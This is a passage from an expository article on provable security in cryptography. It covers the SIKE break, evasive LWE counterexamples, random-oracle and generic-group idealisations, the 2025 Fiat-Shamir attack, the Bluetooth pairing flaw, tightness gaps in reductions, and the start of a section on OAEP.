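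SIDH's security depended on the assumption that these extra points don't help anyone find the secret map. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE, an encryption scheme based on SIDH, to the fourth round of its competition. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys for SIKE's smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on a single processor core. They used the extra points and a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to test guesses about part of the secret path, so they could recover the path piece by piece. Damien Robert soon extended the attack to every starting curve, and no reasonable choice of parameters could make the scheme secure.

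The attack doesn't solve the more general problem of finding an isogeny between two given curves, and it doesn't apply to schemes that don't publish the extra points, such as CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign. Designers have since used Kani's theorem to make newer versions of SQIsign faster. SIKE is no longer usable. Google and Cloudflare tested it on web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange, so breaking SIKE alone doesn't reveal that traffic.

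SIDH's assumption was falsifiable and had gone unbroken for eleven years, but it met Goldwasser and Kalai's rule less well. The extra points were included only because the protocol needed them, so mathematicians who studied isogenies for other purposes had little reason to ask what information the points revealed.

### Evasive LWE: one name for several assumptions

Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary independently introduced *evasive LWE* in 2022 to build kinds of encryption that nobody could derive from standard LWE. The adversary sees a public matrix B and the noisy products sB + e, where s is a secret list and e is the noise. The adversary also receives a matrix D with small entries for which BD equals another matrix, P. Multiplying the noisy products by D gives a noisy version of sP. The assumption is, roughly, that D doesn't help the adversary in any other way. More fully, if noisy versions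 of sB and sP with fresh errors look random together, then sB + e still looks random to someone who has D.

Evasive LWE is meant to hold for many ways of choosing P. In *private-coin* versions, whoever chooses P may keep the random choices secret and give the adversary extra data, which could include a scrambled program that recognises genuine LWE samples, but only for a user who supplies D. Nobody has D in the "if" part of the assumption, so the program is useless there, but in the "then" part the adversary has D and can use the program to recognise the samples. Huang, Hung and Yamada (2025), in *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE*, report that the most general private-coin version is considered quite implausible because of such attacks. *Evasive LWE Assumptions* (2024) found that published papers used the name "evasive LWE" for significantly different assumptions,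 and gave simple counterexamples to three private-coin versions, assuming only standard LWE.

Designers had regarded *public-coin* versions, in which the adversary sees all the random choices behind P, as the safe ones. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2025) presented what they believe are the first attacks on these versions. One applies to a circular version, in which the adversary also sees an encryption of the secret under itself. Another applies to Wee's original version, but only if the fresh errors in the "if" part are larger than the errors in the "then" part. Larger errors hide more, so the "if" part can hold even when the "then" part is false.

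A related assumption, *adaptive LWE*, lets the attacker choose some inputs after seeing the public matrices. *Succinct Oblivious Tensor Evaluation and Applications* (2025) refutes it when the number of matrices can grow independently of the other parameters. Its attack fails in the parameter range where security follows from a strong form of standard LWE.

None of these results weakens standard LWE, and none breaks public-coin evasive LWE with suitable error sizes. Researchers still build on evasive LWE, but more carefully. *Decentralized Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (2025), for example, generates nearly everything with public random choices to avoid the known counterexamples. One vector has to stay private, because an adversary who knew it could break the scheme directly. Anyone evaluating a scheme "based on evasive LWE" in 2026 therefore has to find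 out which version it uses. In his 2013 note *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldreich had already urged theorists never to claim a construction without also stating the exact assumption.

### Proximity gaps: a conjecture that made proofs shorter

Several blockchain companies use short proofs to show that they have processed large batches of transactions correctly. Many of these systems encode the record of a computation as the values, at n points, of a polynomial with k coefficients, where k is well below n. The verifier must check that a list of n values is close to such a polynomial, meaning that the two agree at most of the points. To save work, the verifier combines many lists using random multipliers and checks only the combination.

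This is safe only if combining bad lists almost never produces a good one. A *proximity gap* theorem guarantees this for lists that differ from every permitted polynomial in more than a certain fraction of places. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved such a theorem in 2020 for fractions up to 1 − √ρ, where ρ = k/n, and conjectured that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ. If ρ is 1/4, these limits are 1/2 and 3/4.

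The difference affects how many checks every proof needs. A list that is wrong in half its places passes one random spot check with probability 1/2, so the verifier needs 128 checks to reduce a cheater's chance to 2^-128. If the list must be wrong in three quarters of its places, 64 checks are enough. Some deployed systems relied on the conjecture and made about half as many checks as the theorem would have required.

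In November 2025 several papers, including one by Diamond and Gruen and another by Crites and Stewart, disproved the strongest forms of the conjecture. Unlike the assumption that factoring is hard, the conjecture was a purely mathematical claim that did not depend on computing power, so a counterexample settled it. Very close to the 1 − ρ limit, combinations of bad lists look good too often. The counterexamples did not provide a way to forge a proof in a deployed system. The theorem up to 1 − √ρ still holds, and Crites and Stewart proposed a modified conjecture that stops slightly short of the old limit.

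Designers could adopt the weaker conjecture, which requires a few extra checks, or rely only on the theorem, which requires about twice as many. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the development of one of the largest blockchains, took the more cautious option by asking teams building proof systems for Ethereum to reach 128 bits of security without such conjectures by the end of 2026.

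## Idealised components: random oracles and generic groups

A proof system that no longer assumes the proximity-gap conjecture still depends on a hash function, and its security proof usually treats that function as perfectly random. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced this idealisation, the *random oracle model*, in 1993. The oracle gives a fresh random answer to each new input and repeats that answer to anyone who submits the same input again. A real hash function is a short public program, so it cannot work this way.

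The random oracle model lets the solver in a reduction see every input the adversary hashes and choose the outputs, as long as they look random to the adversary. The solver can do this because the adversary has to query an oracle to compute a hash, and the solver simulates that oracle. An adversary attacking a real scheme computes SHA-256 on its own machine, where the solver can't see the inputs or choose the outputs.

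### Signing without the key

Both powers appear in the proof for *full-domain hash*, which repairs textbook RSA signatures. The signer hashes the message m to a number H(m) between 0 and N − 1, and the signature is the e-th root of H(m) modulo N. This stops the forgeries that work against the textbook scheme. Multiplying two signatures gives an e-th root of the product of their hashes, but a forger can use it only by finding a message that hashes to that product.

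In the proof, the solver receives N, e and a number y, and must find the e-th root of y. It can't sign in the normal way because it doesn't know the factors of N. Suppose the forger hashes at most q different messages, including every message it wants signed and the one it finally forges. The solver proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the forger N and e as the public key, and secretly picks one of the q hash queries at random.
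2. It answers that query with y.
3. For every other message, it picks a random r, gives the remainder of r^e as the hash, and remembers r.
4. If the forger requests a signature on one of those other messages, the solver returns r.
5. If the forger produces a signature on the message whose hash is y, that signature is the root the solver wanted.

With N = 55 and e = 3, suppose the solver needs the cube root of 13 modulo 55. When the forger hashes "pay Eve", the solver answers 13. When the forger hashes "hello", the solver picks r = 4 and answers 9, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 55. The solver can then imitate the signer by giving 4 as the signature on "hello". A forger attacks the textbook scheme in the same way, by picking the signature first and cubing it. If the forger then produces a valid signature on "pay Eve", it must be 7, the cube root the solver needs.

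The forger can't detect the substitution, because r^e is as evenly distributed as r. The solver fails if the forger requests a signature on the planted message or forges a signature on a different one. It therefore succeeds about 1/q as often as the forger, a loss that matters when the theorem is applied with concrete numbers.

Nobody can make a real hash function output a value chosen in this way, so the proof doesn't carry over to the scheme people run. Boldyreva and Fischlin (2006), in *On the Security of OAEP*, regard such proofs as only heuristic evidence. They also cite work by Dodis and colleagues suggesting that full-domain hash with RSA may not be secure in the *standard model*, where every component is a real algorithm.

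### A scheme that every real hash function breaks

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that a scheme can be secure in the random oracle model but insecure with any real hash function. A simplified version of their construction starts with any secure signature scheme and adds a contrived rule. Before signing, the signer treats the message as a program, runs it on the message itself, and compares the output with the hash of the message. If they match, the signer outputs the private key. Otherwise it signs normally.

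This scheme is still secure with a random oracle. A forger has to write a program before learning its hash, and a 256-bit random hash matches the program's output with probability 2^-256. Even a forger who tries 2^80 programs has at most a 2^-176 chance of finding a match.

With a real hash function, the forger submits the code of that function as the message. When the signer runs the code on itself, the output is the hash of the message, so the signer gives up the key. Choosing a better hash function doesn't help, since the attack needs only the fact that the function has code. (In the full construction the forger also supplies a short proof of what the program outputs, so that the signer can check even a slow hash function quickly.)

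Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi couldn't agree on what followed from this, and their paper ends with three different conclusions. One reading is that the model is unsound, since a proof in it doesn't imply that the scheme is secure with SHA-256, or that any secure choice of hash function exists. Koblitz and Menezes defend the model, pointing out that despite researchers' best efforts, the only failures had been contrived protocols that violate obvious cryptographic principles, such as a signer that runs untrusted messages as programs and sometimes publishes its key.

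They also argue that avoiding random oracles can make a scheme worse. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed an RSA signature scheme whose proof doesn't need one. Bob publishes a modulus N and a number t, and his signature s on m satisfies s^h(m) = t modulo N, where h(m) is the hash of the message. Suppose N = 77, t = 51 and Bob has signed a lottery number whose hash is 7. His signature is 2, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 51 when divided by 77. A thief can pick a new modulus, say 55, and register (55, 18) as their own public key, because 128 leaves remainder 18 when divided by 55. Bob's signature is now valid under the thief's key too, so the thief can claim the winning ticket. The usual definition of forgery doesn't cover this attack. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed e aren't vulnerable to it.

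The RSA padding method OAEP uses two random oracles. Boldyreva and Fischlin looked for properties that would let a real function replace either one while the other stayed ideal. If the scheme stays secure under each replacement separately, an attack would have to exploit weaknesses in the two functions together, or in RSA itself. Boldyreva and Fischlin could replace both oracles at once for a weaker security goal and a restricted version of OAEP.

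Koblitz and Menezes mention Daniel Bernstein's suggestion to treat an idealised component as a restriction on the adversary, who promises not to exploit any feature of that component. On this view, a random-oracle proof covers every attack that uses the hash function only by computing its outputs. It does not cover the attack on the contrived scheme, because that attack uses the function's code.

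### Fiat-Shamir: replacing the verifier with a hash

Until 2025, defenders of the model could say that no standard scheme had failed in this way. The exception that year involved the *Fiat-Shamir method*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986 to turn a conversation between a prover and a verifier into a single message.

Suppose Alice wants to prove that she knows the secret exponent a behind her public key g^a. In the toy group with p = 23 and g = 2, her secret is 3 and her public key is 8. She picks a random k, say 5, and sends R = 2⁵ = 9 modulo 23. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 4. Alice answers with z = k + ca = 17, or 6 modulo 11. The verifier checks that g^z equals R·(g^a)^c, and both are 18 modulo 23.

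The order of the messages matters because a cheat who knew in advance that the challenge would be 4 could choose the answer first, say z = 2, and work backwards to R = 2. The check would succeed because 2² = 4 and 2·8⁴ also leaves remainder 4. If the group is large and the challenge arrives only after R, the cheat can succeed this way only by luck.

In the Fiat-Shamir version, Alice computes the challenge c herself by hashing R together with the other public information. If the hash function is a random oracle, a cheat still has to fix R before learning c. They can discard R and try again, but each attempt has only a small chance of producing a challenge they can answer. Many signature schemes and most of the short proofs used by blockchain companies rely on this method.

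### The 2025 attack

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system based on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The prover tries to show that a program, run on a private input, gave a certain output. It first commits to the private input, which fixes the input without revealing it. The verifier then sends random challenges that reduce the claim about the output to simpler claims about earlier steps. When the verifier sends these challenges live, it almost never accepts a false claim.

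A small example shows how knowing a challenge early helps a dishonest prover. Suppose a program outputs two numbers, u and v, and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier picks a random r and checks only that u(1 − r) + vr is 0 modulo 97. If the true output isn't (0, 0), this holds for at most one value of r, so the verifier will very likely catch the prover.

But a program that could compute r itself could output u = r and v = r − 1. With r = 10, the output is (10, 9), and the combination is 10·(−9) + 9·10 = 0. The output is never (0, 0), yet it always passes the check. The prover can then answer every remaining question honestly.

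Under Fiat-Shamir, r is the hash of information that a program can reconstruct. Given the private input, the program can compute the commitment and then apply the hash function to obtain r, the challenge the prover will face. Khovratovich and colleagues built programs along these lines for every hash function. A random oracle would have prevented the attack, because no program can contain one.

The prover must have some influence over which program it proves things about, and the proof system must accept programs complex enough to compute the commitment and the hash. However, for any program, Khovratovich and colleagues could construct another that computes the same function but lets a cheating prover get any desired output accepted, so testing the program's behaviour wouldn't reveal the problem. They also found versions of the attack in which the program doesn't depend on the particular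 cryptographic functions in use, but these need far more complex programs or extra assumptions.

One countermeasure is to choose a hash function too complex for any program the system accepts to compute. This conflicts with a common way of compressing many proofs into one, which is to prove that a program checked the earlier proofs. That program has to compute their Fiat-Shamir hashes, so designers have chosen hash functions that are efficient to compute inside a proof. Later in 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a different remedy, a strengthened form of Fiat-Shamir intended to resist this kind of self-reference.

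Commentators disagreed about how worrying the attack is. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it exciting as theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, since the situations it covers are still "highly contrived". A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in totally insecure schemes.

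The contrived part is now the program, not the proof system. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that proves facts about one fixed program it wrote itself, but much less so for a service that accepts programs from strangers, because a dishonest stranger would submit exactly such a program. Full-domain-hash signatures look safer, because the 1998 and 2025 attacks both rely on the scheme running or reasoning about the hash function's code, and a full-domain-hash signer does nothing with a message except hash it. This is a reason for confidence in these signatures, but it doesn't prove them secure.

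### Generic groups

The *generic group model* idealises groups as the random oracle model idealises hash functions. It replaces each group element with a random label, and an oracle combines labels on request. The adversary can multiply elements and see whether two are equal, but it learns nothing else from the labels.

Shoup used this model to prove that finding a from g^a takes about √q steps in a group of prime order q. An adversary that starts with labels for g and g^a can only build elements of the form g^(u+va), for numbers u and v that it knows. It learns something about a only when two differently built elements are equal, and any such pair is equal for at most one value of a. After k elements there are about k²/2 pairs, so the chance that one of them reveals a is at most about k²/(2q). If q is about 2^256 and k is 2^100, this bound is about 2^-57.

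Real group elements have structure that random labels lack. In the group of remainders modulo p, they are ordinary numbers, and factoring many of them into small primes gives an adversary a much faster way to find a than the √q bound suggests. This is why these groups need such large values of p. Koblitz and Menezes therefore consider generic groups much riskier than random oracles. They argue that a well-designed hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to use, while every group in use has some. They attribute confidence in well-chosen elliptic curves to three decades of failed attacks, and they object when a scheme advertised as secure "without random oracles" relies on an exotic assumption supported only by a generic-group proof.

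### Bluetooth pairing

Their main example of what can go wrong is how two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. The devices use a Diffie-Hellman exchange on an elliptic curve, whose points are pairs (x, y) satisfying y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime. Each device picks a secret number, multiplies a public starting point by it (adds the point to itself that many times), and sends the result. Alice's device sends A = (x₁, y₁) and Bob's sends B = (x₂, y₂). Each device then multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both get the same point, and they derive the key from its x-coordinate.

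An intruder between the devices could replace both points. To detect this, the devices exchange random numbers, hash them together with x₁ and x₂, and each display a six-digit number. The owner confirms the pairing if the two displays match.

Lindell's *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009) gave a "rigorous proof" that this procedure is secure. The proof uses no random oracles. According to Fischlin and Sanina's *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, it rests on DDH and modest assumptions about the other components. But Lindell treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates, so his version of the protocol hashed the whole of A and B.

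In 2018 Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, exploited the missing y-coordinates. Their attack also uses the fact that the formulas for adding points never mention b. A device that doesn't check whether a point is on the right curve will calculate with a point from a different one. The simplest version works like this:

1. Alice's device sends (x₁, y₁), and the intruder changes it to (x₁, 0) on the way to Bob. The intruder changes Bob's point to (x₂, 0) in the same way.
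2. The six-digit numbers still match, since they depend only on x₁, x₂ and the random numbers. The owner confirms the pairing.
3. Bob's device multiplies (x₁, 0) by his secret number. The negative of a point (x, y) is (x, −y), so a point with y = 0 is its own negative, and adding it to itself gives the group's zero element. If Bob's secret number is even, the copies cancel in pairs and the result is zero. If it is odd, one copy is left over.
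4. Alice's device does the same with (x₂, 0). If both secret numbers are even, which happens with probability 1/4, both devices derive their key from the zero element.
5. The intruder derives the same key and reads everything the devices send. In the other three cases the keys differ and the pairing fails.

An intruder who keeps intercepting messages can raise the success rate to 50 percent. Before using the key, Alice's device sends a check value computed from it, and the intruder can use this value to determine whether her result was zero or (x₂, 0). If it was zero, the attack continues as before. If it was (x₂, 0), the intruder guesses Bob's result, is right half the time, and from then on decrypts each message and re-encrypts it for the other device. The Bluetooth specification was meant to limit such an intruder to a one-in-a-million chance of success.

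Biham and Neumann tested the attack with a modified Bluetooth adapter that set the y-coordinates to zero itself, so they didn't have to intercept radio signals. Android's software and chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel were vulnerable. Many manufacturers had followed a recommendation to have devices change their secret numbers regularly, but the attack works even if a device picks a new one for every pairing.

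Lindell's version of the protocol would almost always have exposed the intruder, since Alice would have hashed one pair of points and Bob another. His theorem isn't a generic-group proof in the formal sense, because DDH is an assumption about the actual group. Koblitz and Menezes link it to such proofs through the habit of ignoring how a device represents group elements. In this case the notation concealed that the protocol hashed only half of each point and that a received "element" might not belong to the group.

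Fischlin and Sanina identify a second mismatch, which is that Lindell assumed devices pick new secret numbers for each pairing, while the standard allows them to reuse old ones. They conclude that, strictly speaking, his result can't guarantee even basic correctness for the real protocol. They prove a more modest theorem for the whole family of Bluetooth pairing methods, which is that if no active attacker is present when two devices first pair, their later connections are secure.

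The fix for the 2018 attack is to check that each received point satisfies the curve's equation. The Bluetooth SIG, the industry group that maintains the standard, acknowledges in its notice *Bluetooth Security* that the specification had recommended this check but not required it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, reports that the specification now requires the check and that the SIG tests for it when certifying products.

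## The bound: how much security a reduction carries over

A proof that describes the deployed protocol correctly can still guarantee too little to be useful. Asymptotic theorems don't give a key length, so someone choosing between a 2048-bit and a 4096-bit RSA key needs a *concrete* theorem, in which an adversary that runs for time t and makes q queries succeeds with probability at most ε.

In *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, Bellare and Rogaway (1996) start from a numerical limit on how well anyone can solve the RSA problem in a given time, and derive a limit on how well anyone can forge RSA signatures. The reduction is *tight* if the two limits are almost the same, and *loose* if the second is much weaker.

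Dividing an attack's running time by its success probability gives a convenient measure of the work it requires. An attack that takes 2^50 steps and succeeds once in 2^30 attempts requires about 2^80 steps per success. The *tightness gap* is the solver's work divided by the adversary's.

### Full-domain hash in numbers

NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA modulus at 112 bits of security, which means breaking it should take about 2^112 operations. In the original proof for full-domain hash, the solver must guess which hash query the forger will attack, so the gap equals the number of hash queries. Forgers compute hashes on their own machines, so only their computing power limits this number. Bellare and Rogaway allow for 2^60.

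The solver's work is then 2^60 times the forger's. Since the solver's work must be at least 2^112, the forger's must be at least 2^52. This guarantee is very weak. The theorem doesn't rule out a forger that computes 2^60 hashes and always succeeds, because computing that many hashes takes more than 2^52 steps.

Nobody has found such a forger. With a good hash function, the best known attack is still to factor the modulus, which takes about 2^112 work. The theorem proves that a forger must do at least 2^52 work, but it is not evidence that 2^52 would be enough.

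Coron, in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000), improved the guarantee without changing the scheme. His solver plants its problem y in many hash answers instead of one. For each message, it picks a random r and returns as the hash either r^e, as in the original proof, or y·r^e. If the forger signs a message whose hash is y·r^e, the solver divides the signature by r to get the e-th root of y. With N = 55, e = 3, y = 13 and r = 4, the planted hash is 13·9 = 117, or 7 modulo 55. The valid signature is 28, and dividing it by 4 gives 7, the cube root of 13 modulo 55.

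The solver fails if the forger requests a signature on a planted message, so it shouldn't plant too many. If the forger requests 99 signatures, the best choice is to plant y in 1 percent of the answers. The solver can then sign all 99 messages with probability 0.99^99, or about 0.37, and the forgery is useful with probability 0.01. The solver therefore succeeds about once for every 270 forgeries. In general the gap is about 2.7 times the number of signatures, however many hashes the forger computes.

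With 2^30 signatures, the guarantee rises from 2^52 to about 2^81. A forger that runs for 2^60 steps then succeeds with probability at most about one in 1.5 million. Signers can also limit how many messages they sign, and a limit of 2^20 would raise the guarantee to about 2^91.

Coron later argued that every reduction must lose a factor of the number of signatures. In *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, Kakvi and Kiltz found that his argument holds only if anyone can check that a public key defines a function that never maps two inputs to the same output. No one knows how to check this for RSA keys with the small exponents used in practice, and for these keys they gave a tight proof under a stronger assumption than the hardness of the RSA problem. Much of the original loss therefore came from the proof technique.

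### When the theorem covers no adversary at all

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. It repeatedly squares the seed modulo N, the product of two secret primes, and outputs the last bit or last few bits of each result. With N = 77 and the seed 3, the first four results are 9, 4, 16 and 25, so the last bits are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Anyone who could distinguish a long output from random bits could factor N.

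Outputting more bits per squaring makes the generator faster. An asymptotic theorem allows a number of bits proportional to log log N, roughly the logarithm of the length of N, but it doesn't give the constant of proportionality, which could be much smaller than 1. For a 768-bit modulus, log log N is about 9.6. Some people concluded from this that 9 bits per squaring were safe, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

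Koblitz and Menezes (2006), in *Another Look at "Provable Security". II*, examined this recommendation. When they put a 768-bit modulus and 9 bits per squaring into the best concrete theorems, one of them guaranteed security against adversaries whose running time was at most a huge negative number. The other gave 2 raised to a large negative power. One such bound appears in *A Survey of Results on the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Number Generator*. For ten million bits of output and an advantage of 0.01, it comes to about −2^192 clock cycles. No algorithm runs for less than zero time, so the theorem doesn't cover any adversary. (Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA modulus in 2009, so nobody should use this length now anyway.)

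A loose proof can also encourage designers to choose parameters that are too small. QUAD's designers based the stream cipher's security proof on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations, and published speeds for three parameter sets. Koblitz and Menezes report that Yang and colleagues broke the cipher for one set, solved the underlying equations for another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third.

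The gap is even larger for Regev's theorem, which connects learning with errors (LWE) to the hardest cases of a lattice problem. For one reasonable choice of parameters, Koblitz and Menezes cite a gap of 2^504. An attack on LWE that took 2^60 steps would therefore yield only a quantum algorithm that takes 2^564 steps on the lattice problem. The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert describes such theorems as "a hard-and-fast guarantee" that a cryptosystem is at least as hard to break as the hardest cases of a lattice problem. Koblitz and Menezes reply that the guarantee would be meaningful in practice only if the reductions were tight and the particular lattice problem were known to be hard. The theorem is still evidence that random LWE problems have no structural weakness, but cryptographers can't use it to choose a key length.

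### A gap that matches a real attack

A reduction that guesses which of n users the adversary will attack loses a factor of n. For message authentication codes, this loss reflects an actual drop in security. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar showed in *Another Look at Tightness* (2011) that designers who ignore it can end up with less security than they intended.

Suppose a million users (about 2^20) each have an 80-bit MAC key. The adversary gets each of them to compute a tag on the same message and stores the tags in a table. It then tries keys, computing the message's tag under each one and looking it up in the table. Each trial tests a key against all the users at once, so the adversary expects to find somebody's key after about 2^60 trials instead of 2^80. It can then forge that user's messages. The reduction also guarantees about 2^60, so no better proof could raise the figure for this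 scheme.

The adversary can't choose whose key it finds, so the attack is less useful against a particular person. That limitation hardly helps a bank, which has to protect every account. Longer keys solve the problem, since an attack on 2^32 users with 128-bit keys still takes about 2^96 trials. Chatterjee and colleagues also found multi-user attacks on encryption schemes that had single-user proofs.

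Morgan, Pass and Shi proved in *On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs* that black-box reductions from standard assumptions can't be tight if the adversary can also steal some users' keys during the attack.

### HMAC and the algorithms nobody can write down

A concrete bound also depends on which algorithms count as attacks. This question caused a dispute over HMAC, a widely used MAC built from a hash function. The proofs mostly concern NMAC, a close relative with two secret keys. The hash function processes a message block by block, using a *compression function* f to combine each block with a running value of c bits. NMAC hashes the message with the first key as the initial running value, then hashes the result with the second key as the initial value. For the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, c is 128 and 160 respectively.

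The first security proof for NMAC, from 1996, assumed that collisions, meaning two messages with the same hash, are hard to find. That turned out to be false for some real hash functions. In 2006 Bellare published a proof that assumed only that the compression function f, with a secret starting value as its key, is indistinguishable from a random function. He took guessing the key to be the best attack on f and concluded that NMAC was secure for up to about 2^(c/2)/r queries, where c is the length of f's output in bits and r is the number of blocks in a message. With r = 2^20, that gives 2^44 queries for MD5 and 2^60 for SHA-1.

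The solver in Bellare's proof uses a pair of messages that maximizes a certain probability. Such a pair must exist, so a program with the pair built into it also exists, but nobody can write that program because nobody has a feasible way to find the pair. Cryptographers call such algorithms *non-uniform*, though Koblitz and Menezes prefer "non-constructible".

Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that if the solver may contain information nobody can find, then f has to resist attackers that contain such information too. For a given block y, consider the fifth bit of f's output under each of the 2^128 possible MD5 keys. This bit will almost never be 1 for exactly half the keys, just as 2^128 coin tosses almost never give exactly half heads. The imbalance is typically around 2^-64. An attacker with the most unbalanced y built in asks for the output on y and looks at the fifth bit. Its advantage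 is tiny, but still far greater than the 2^-128 chance of guessing the key in one try.

When Koblitz and Menezes repeated Bellare's analysis with this attack, the guarantee fell to at most 2^(c/4)/√r queries, or 2^22 for MD5 and 2^30 for SHA-1. They considered the weaker guarantee of little practical value. Their calculation doesn't yield an attack on HMAC, because nobody can find the required y.

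According to Bernstein's *The HMAC brawl* (2012), Bellare contacted Koblitz and Menezes within two weeks of their paper and strongly objected to their language, especially the word "flaw". In an email that they quote, he argued that concrete security is "inherently non-uniform" and that people had understood this from the start. This view is reasonable because a concrete assumption about one fixed function covers every program that runs within a time limit, including programs that happen to contain lucky values. Bellare and Rogaway's 1996 definition counts a program's length as part of its running time, which limits how much such information the program can contain but not how hard the information is to find.

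Bellare and Goldwasser argued in lecture notes that a proof against non-uniform adversaries is better because it covers more adversaries. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the hardness assumption becomes stronger too, so neither kind of theorem implies the other. Decades of failed attacks on a function are evidence only against attacks that people can write down.

Bellare's theorem can be correct as he stated it, but the critics were right that his numerical interpretation needed an estimate of the best non-uniform attack. In 2014 Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár published a simpler proof from the same kind of assumption. Its reduction can be written down, so HMAC's security doesn't have to depend on the disputed argument.

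The same confusion affected the hash-based signature scheme WOTS-PRF. Its designers claimed that at most two keys could map the same input to the same output, because otherwise the underlying function could be attacked. But that attack needs an input and output that nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes report that for a random function with 256-bit keys, the expected maximum is 98 keys, not two. With typical parameters, using 98 instead of two raises the factor lost in the proof from 2^63 to about 2^416.

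### Longer keys, new schemes or stronger nerves

A designer can make up for a loose proof with longer keys. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that full-domain hash, under the original analysis, needs a 3447-bit modulus to match the guarantee that a tight proof gives at 1024 bits. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so signing would take about 38 times as long. Boldyreva (2009), in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, cites a similar estimate for OAEP, which would need keys of 4,000 to 5,000 bits instead of 1024. She calls this "basically impractical".

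Redesigning the scheme can take less computation. PSS, Bellare and Rogaway's alternative to full-domain hash, adds a fresh random string to the message before hashing. Whenever the solver has to sign, it can choose a new random string and prepare a hash whose root it already has. This lets it embed its problem in every hash the forger computes, without guessing which one the forgery will use. PSS takes about as long as full-domain hash at the same key length, and its reduction is tight.

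A small change also improves the reduction for OAEP, which turns the message and a random string into two parts, s and t, and applies RSA to both together. The solver must find the right s among all the strings the adversary hashes, but it can't check a candidate without knowing t. If the sender applies RSA only to s and sends t unencrypted, the solver can check every candidate. Boldyreva proved that the reduction for this version is tight and stays tight no matter how many ciphertexts the adversary sees.

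The third response is to keep the scheme and its usual key length, and treat the loss as an artefact of the proof. Coron's improvement shows that this is sometimes correct, but the MAC attack shows that it can be a mistake. Koblitz and Menezes therefore want designers to take a large gap seriously until someone rules out a matching attack. They also warn against choosing between schemes by tightness alone. If all users share one elliptic curve, there is an easy tight proof that finding some user's private key is as hard as finding a particular user's, but no tight proof is known if each user has a different curve. Tightness alone would therefore favour a shared curve, although common sense suggests that varying the curves makes private keys no less secure.

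### What standards do

Koblitz and Menezes wrote in their survey, last updated in 2021, that standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when recommending key sizes. NIST's 112-bit rating for 2048-bit RSA, for example, reflects how much computation factoring takes and doesn't depend on which signature scheme uses the key. NIST's 2024 standards for quantum-resistant cryptography also base their parameters mainly on the best known attacks. One of these standards derives from SPHINCS+, whose designers had to correct a flawed claim about tightness.

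Concrete bounds influence how much data people may encrypt under one key. In TLS 1.3, the current protocol for protecting web traffic, the recommended limit for the common AES-GCM encryption method is about 24 million full-size records per key. That limit comes from calculating how the adversary's advantage grows with the amount of data.

Tightness also affected an internet standard for Schnorr signatures, which use the Fiat-Shamir method. Galbraith, Malone-Lee and Smart had published a tight proof that attacking many users is no easier than attacking one. Thirteen years later Bernstein found an error in it, and showed that a tight proof was possible if signers included their public key in the hash. The Internet Engineering Task Force then required this. Kiltz, Masny and Pan later found a tight proof without the extra input, but under stronger assumptions. Koblitz and Menezes find the episode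 peculiar, because even for a single user, the known reductions for Schnorr signatures are very loose unless one assumes both a random oracle and a generic group.

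## Errors in published proofs, from OAEP onward

The flawed proof for Schnorr signatures stood for thirteen years before Bernstein found the error, and such delays are common. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs that were wrong. Seven of them had appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's leading conferences, and the papers exposing the errors came two to eleven years after the proofs. A scheme with a wrong proof may still be secure, but its users have no guarantee until someone works out how much of the result can still be proved. OAEP was the first widely used standard for which cryptographers had to face this problem.

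### How OAEP pads a message

OAEP, short for optimal asymmetric encryption padding, prepares a message for RSA or for any other function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a private key. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994. It uses two hash functions, G and H, which the proof treats as random oracles. The sender proceeds as follows:

1. Append a fixed number of zeros to the message, and pick a random string r.
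2. Combine the padded message with G(r), bit by bit as in the one-time pad. Call the result s.
3. Combine r with H(s) in the same way. Call the result t.
4. Apply f to s and t together. The output is the ciphertext.

Suppose the message is 101, the sender appends two zeros, and r is 011. If G(011) = 11001, then s is 10100 XOR 11001, which is 01101. If H(01101) = 110, then t is 011 XOR 110, which is 101.

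The recipient inverts f to get s and t, combines t with H(s) to recover r, and combines s with G(r) to recover the padded message. If the zeros are missing, the recipient rejects the ciphertext. The zeros should make decryption queries useless, because someone who assembles a ciphertext without computing the hashes will almost never produce one that decrypts to a message with the zeros in place.

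OAEP requires little more computation than plain RSA, and its ciphertexts are no longer than the modulus. The industry standards PKCS #1 version 2 and IEEE P1363 adopted it, and it became the recommended replacement for the older PKCS #1 format that Bleichenbacher attacked. It was attractive partly because Bellare and Rogaway were widely believed to have proved it secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks.

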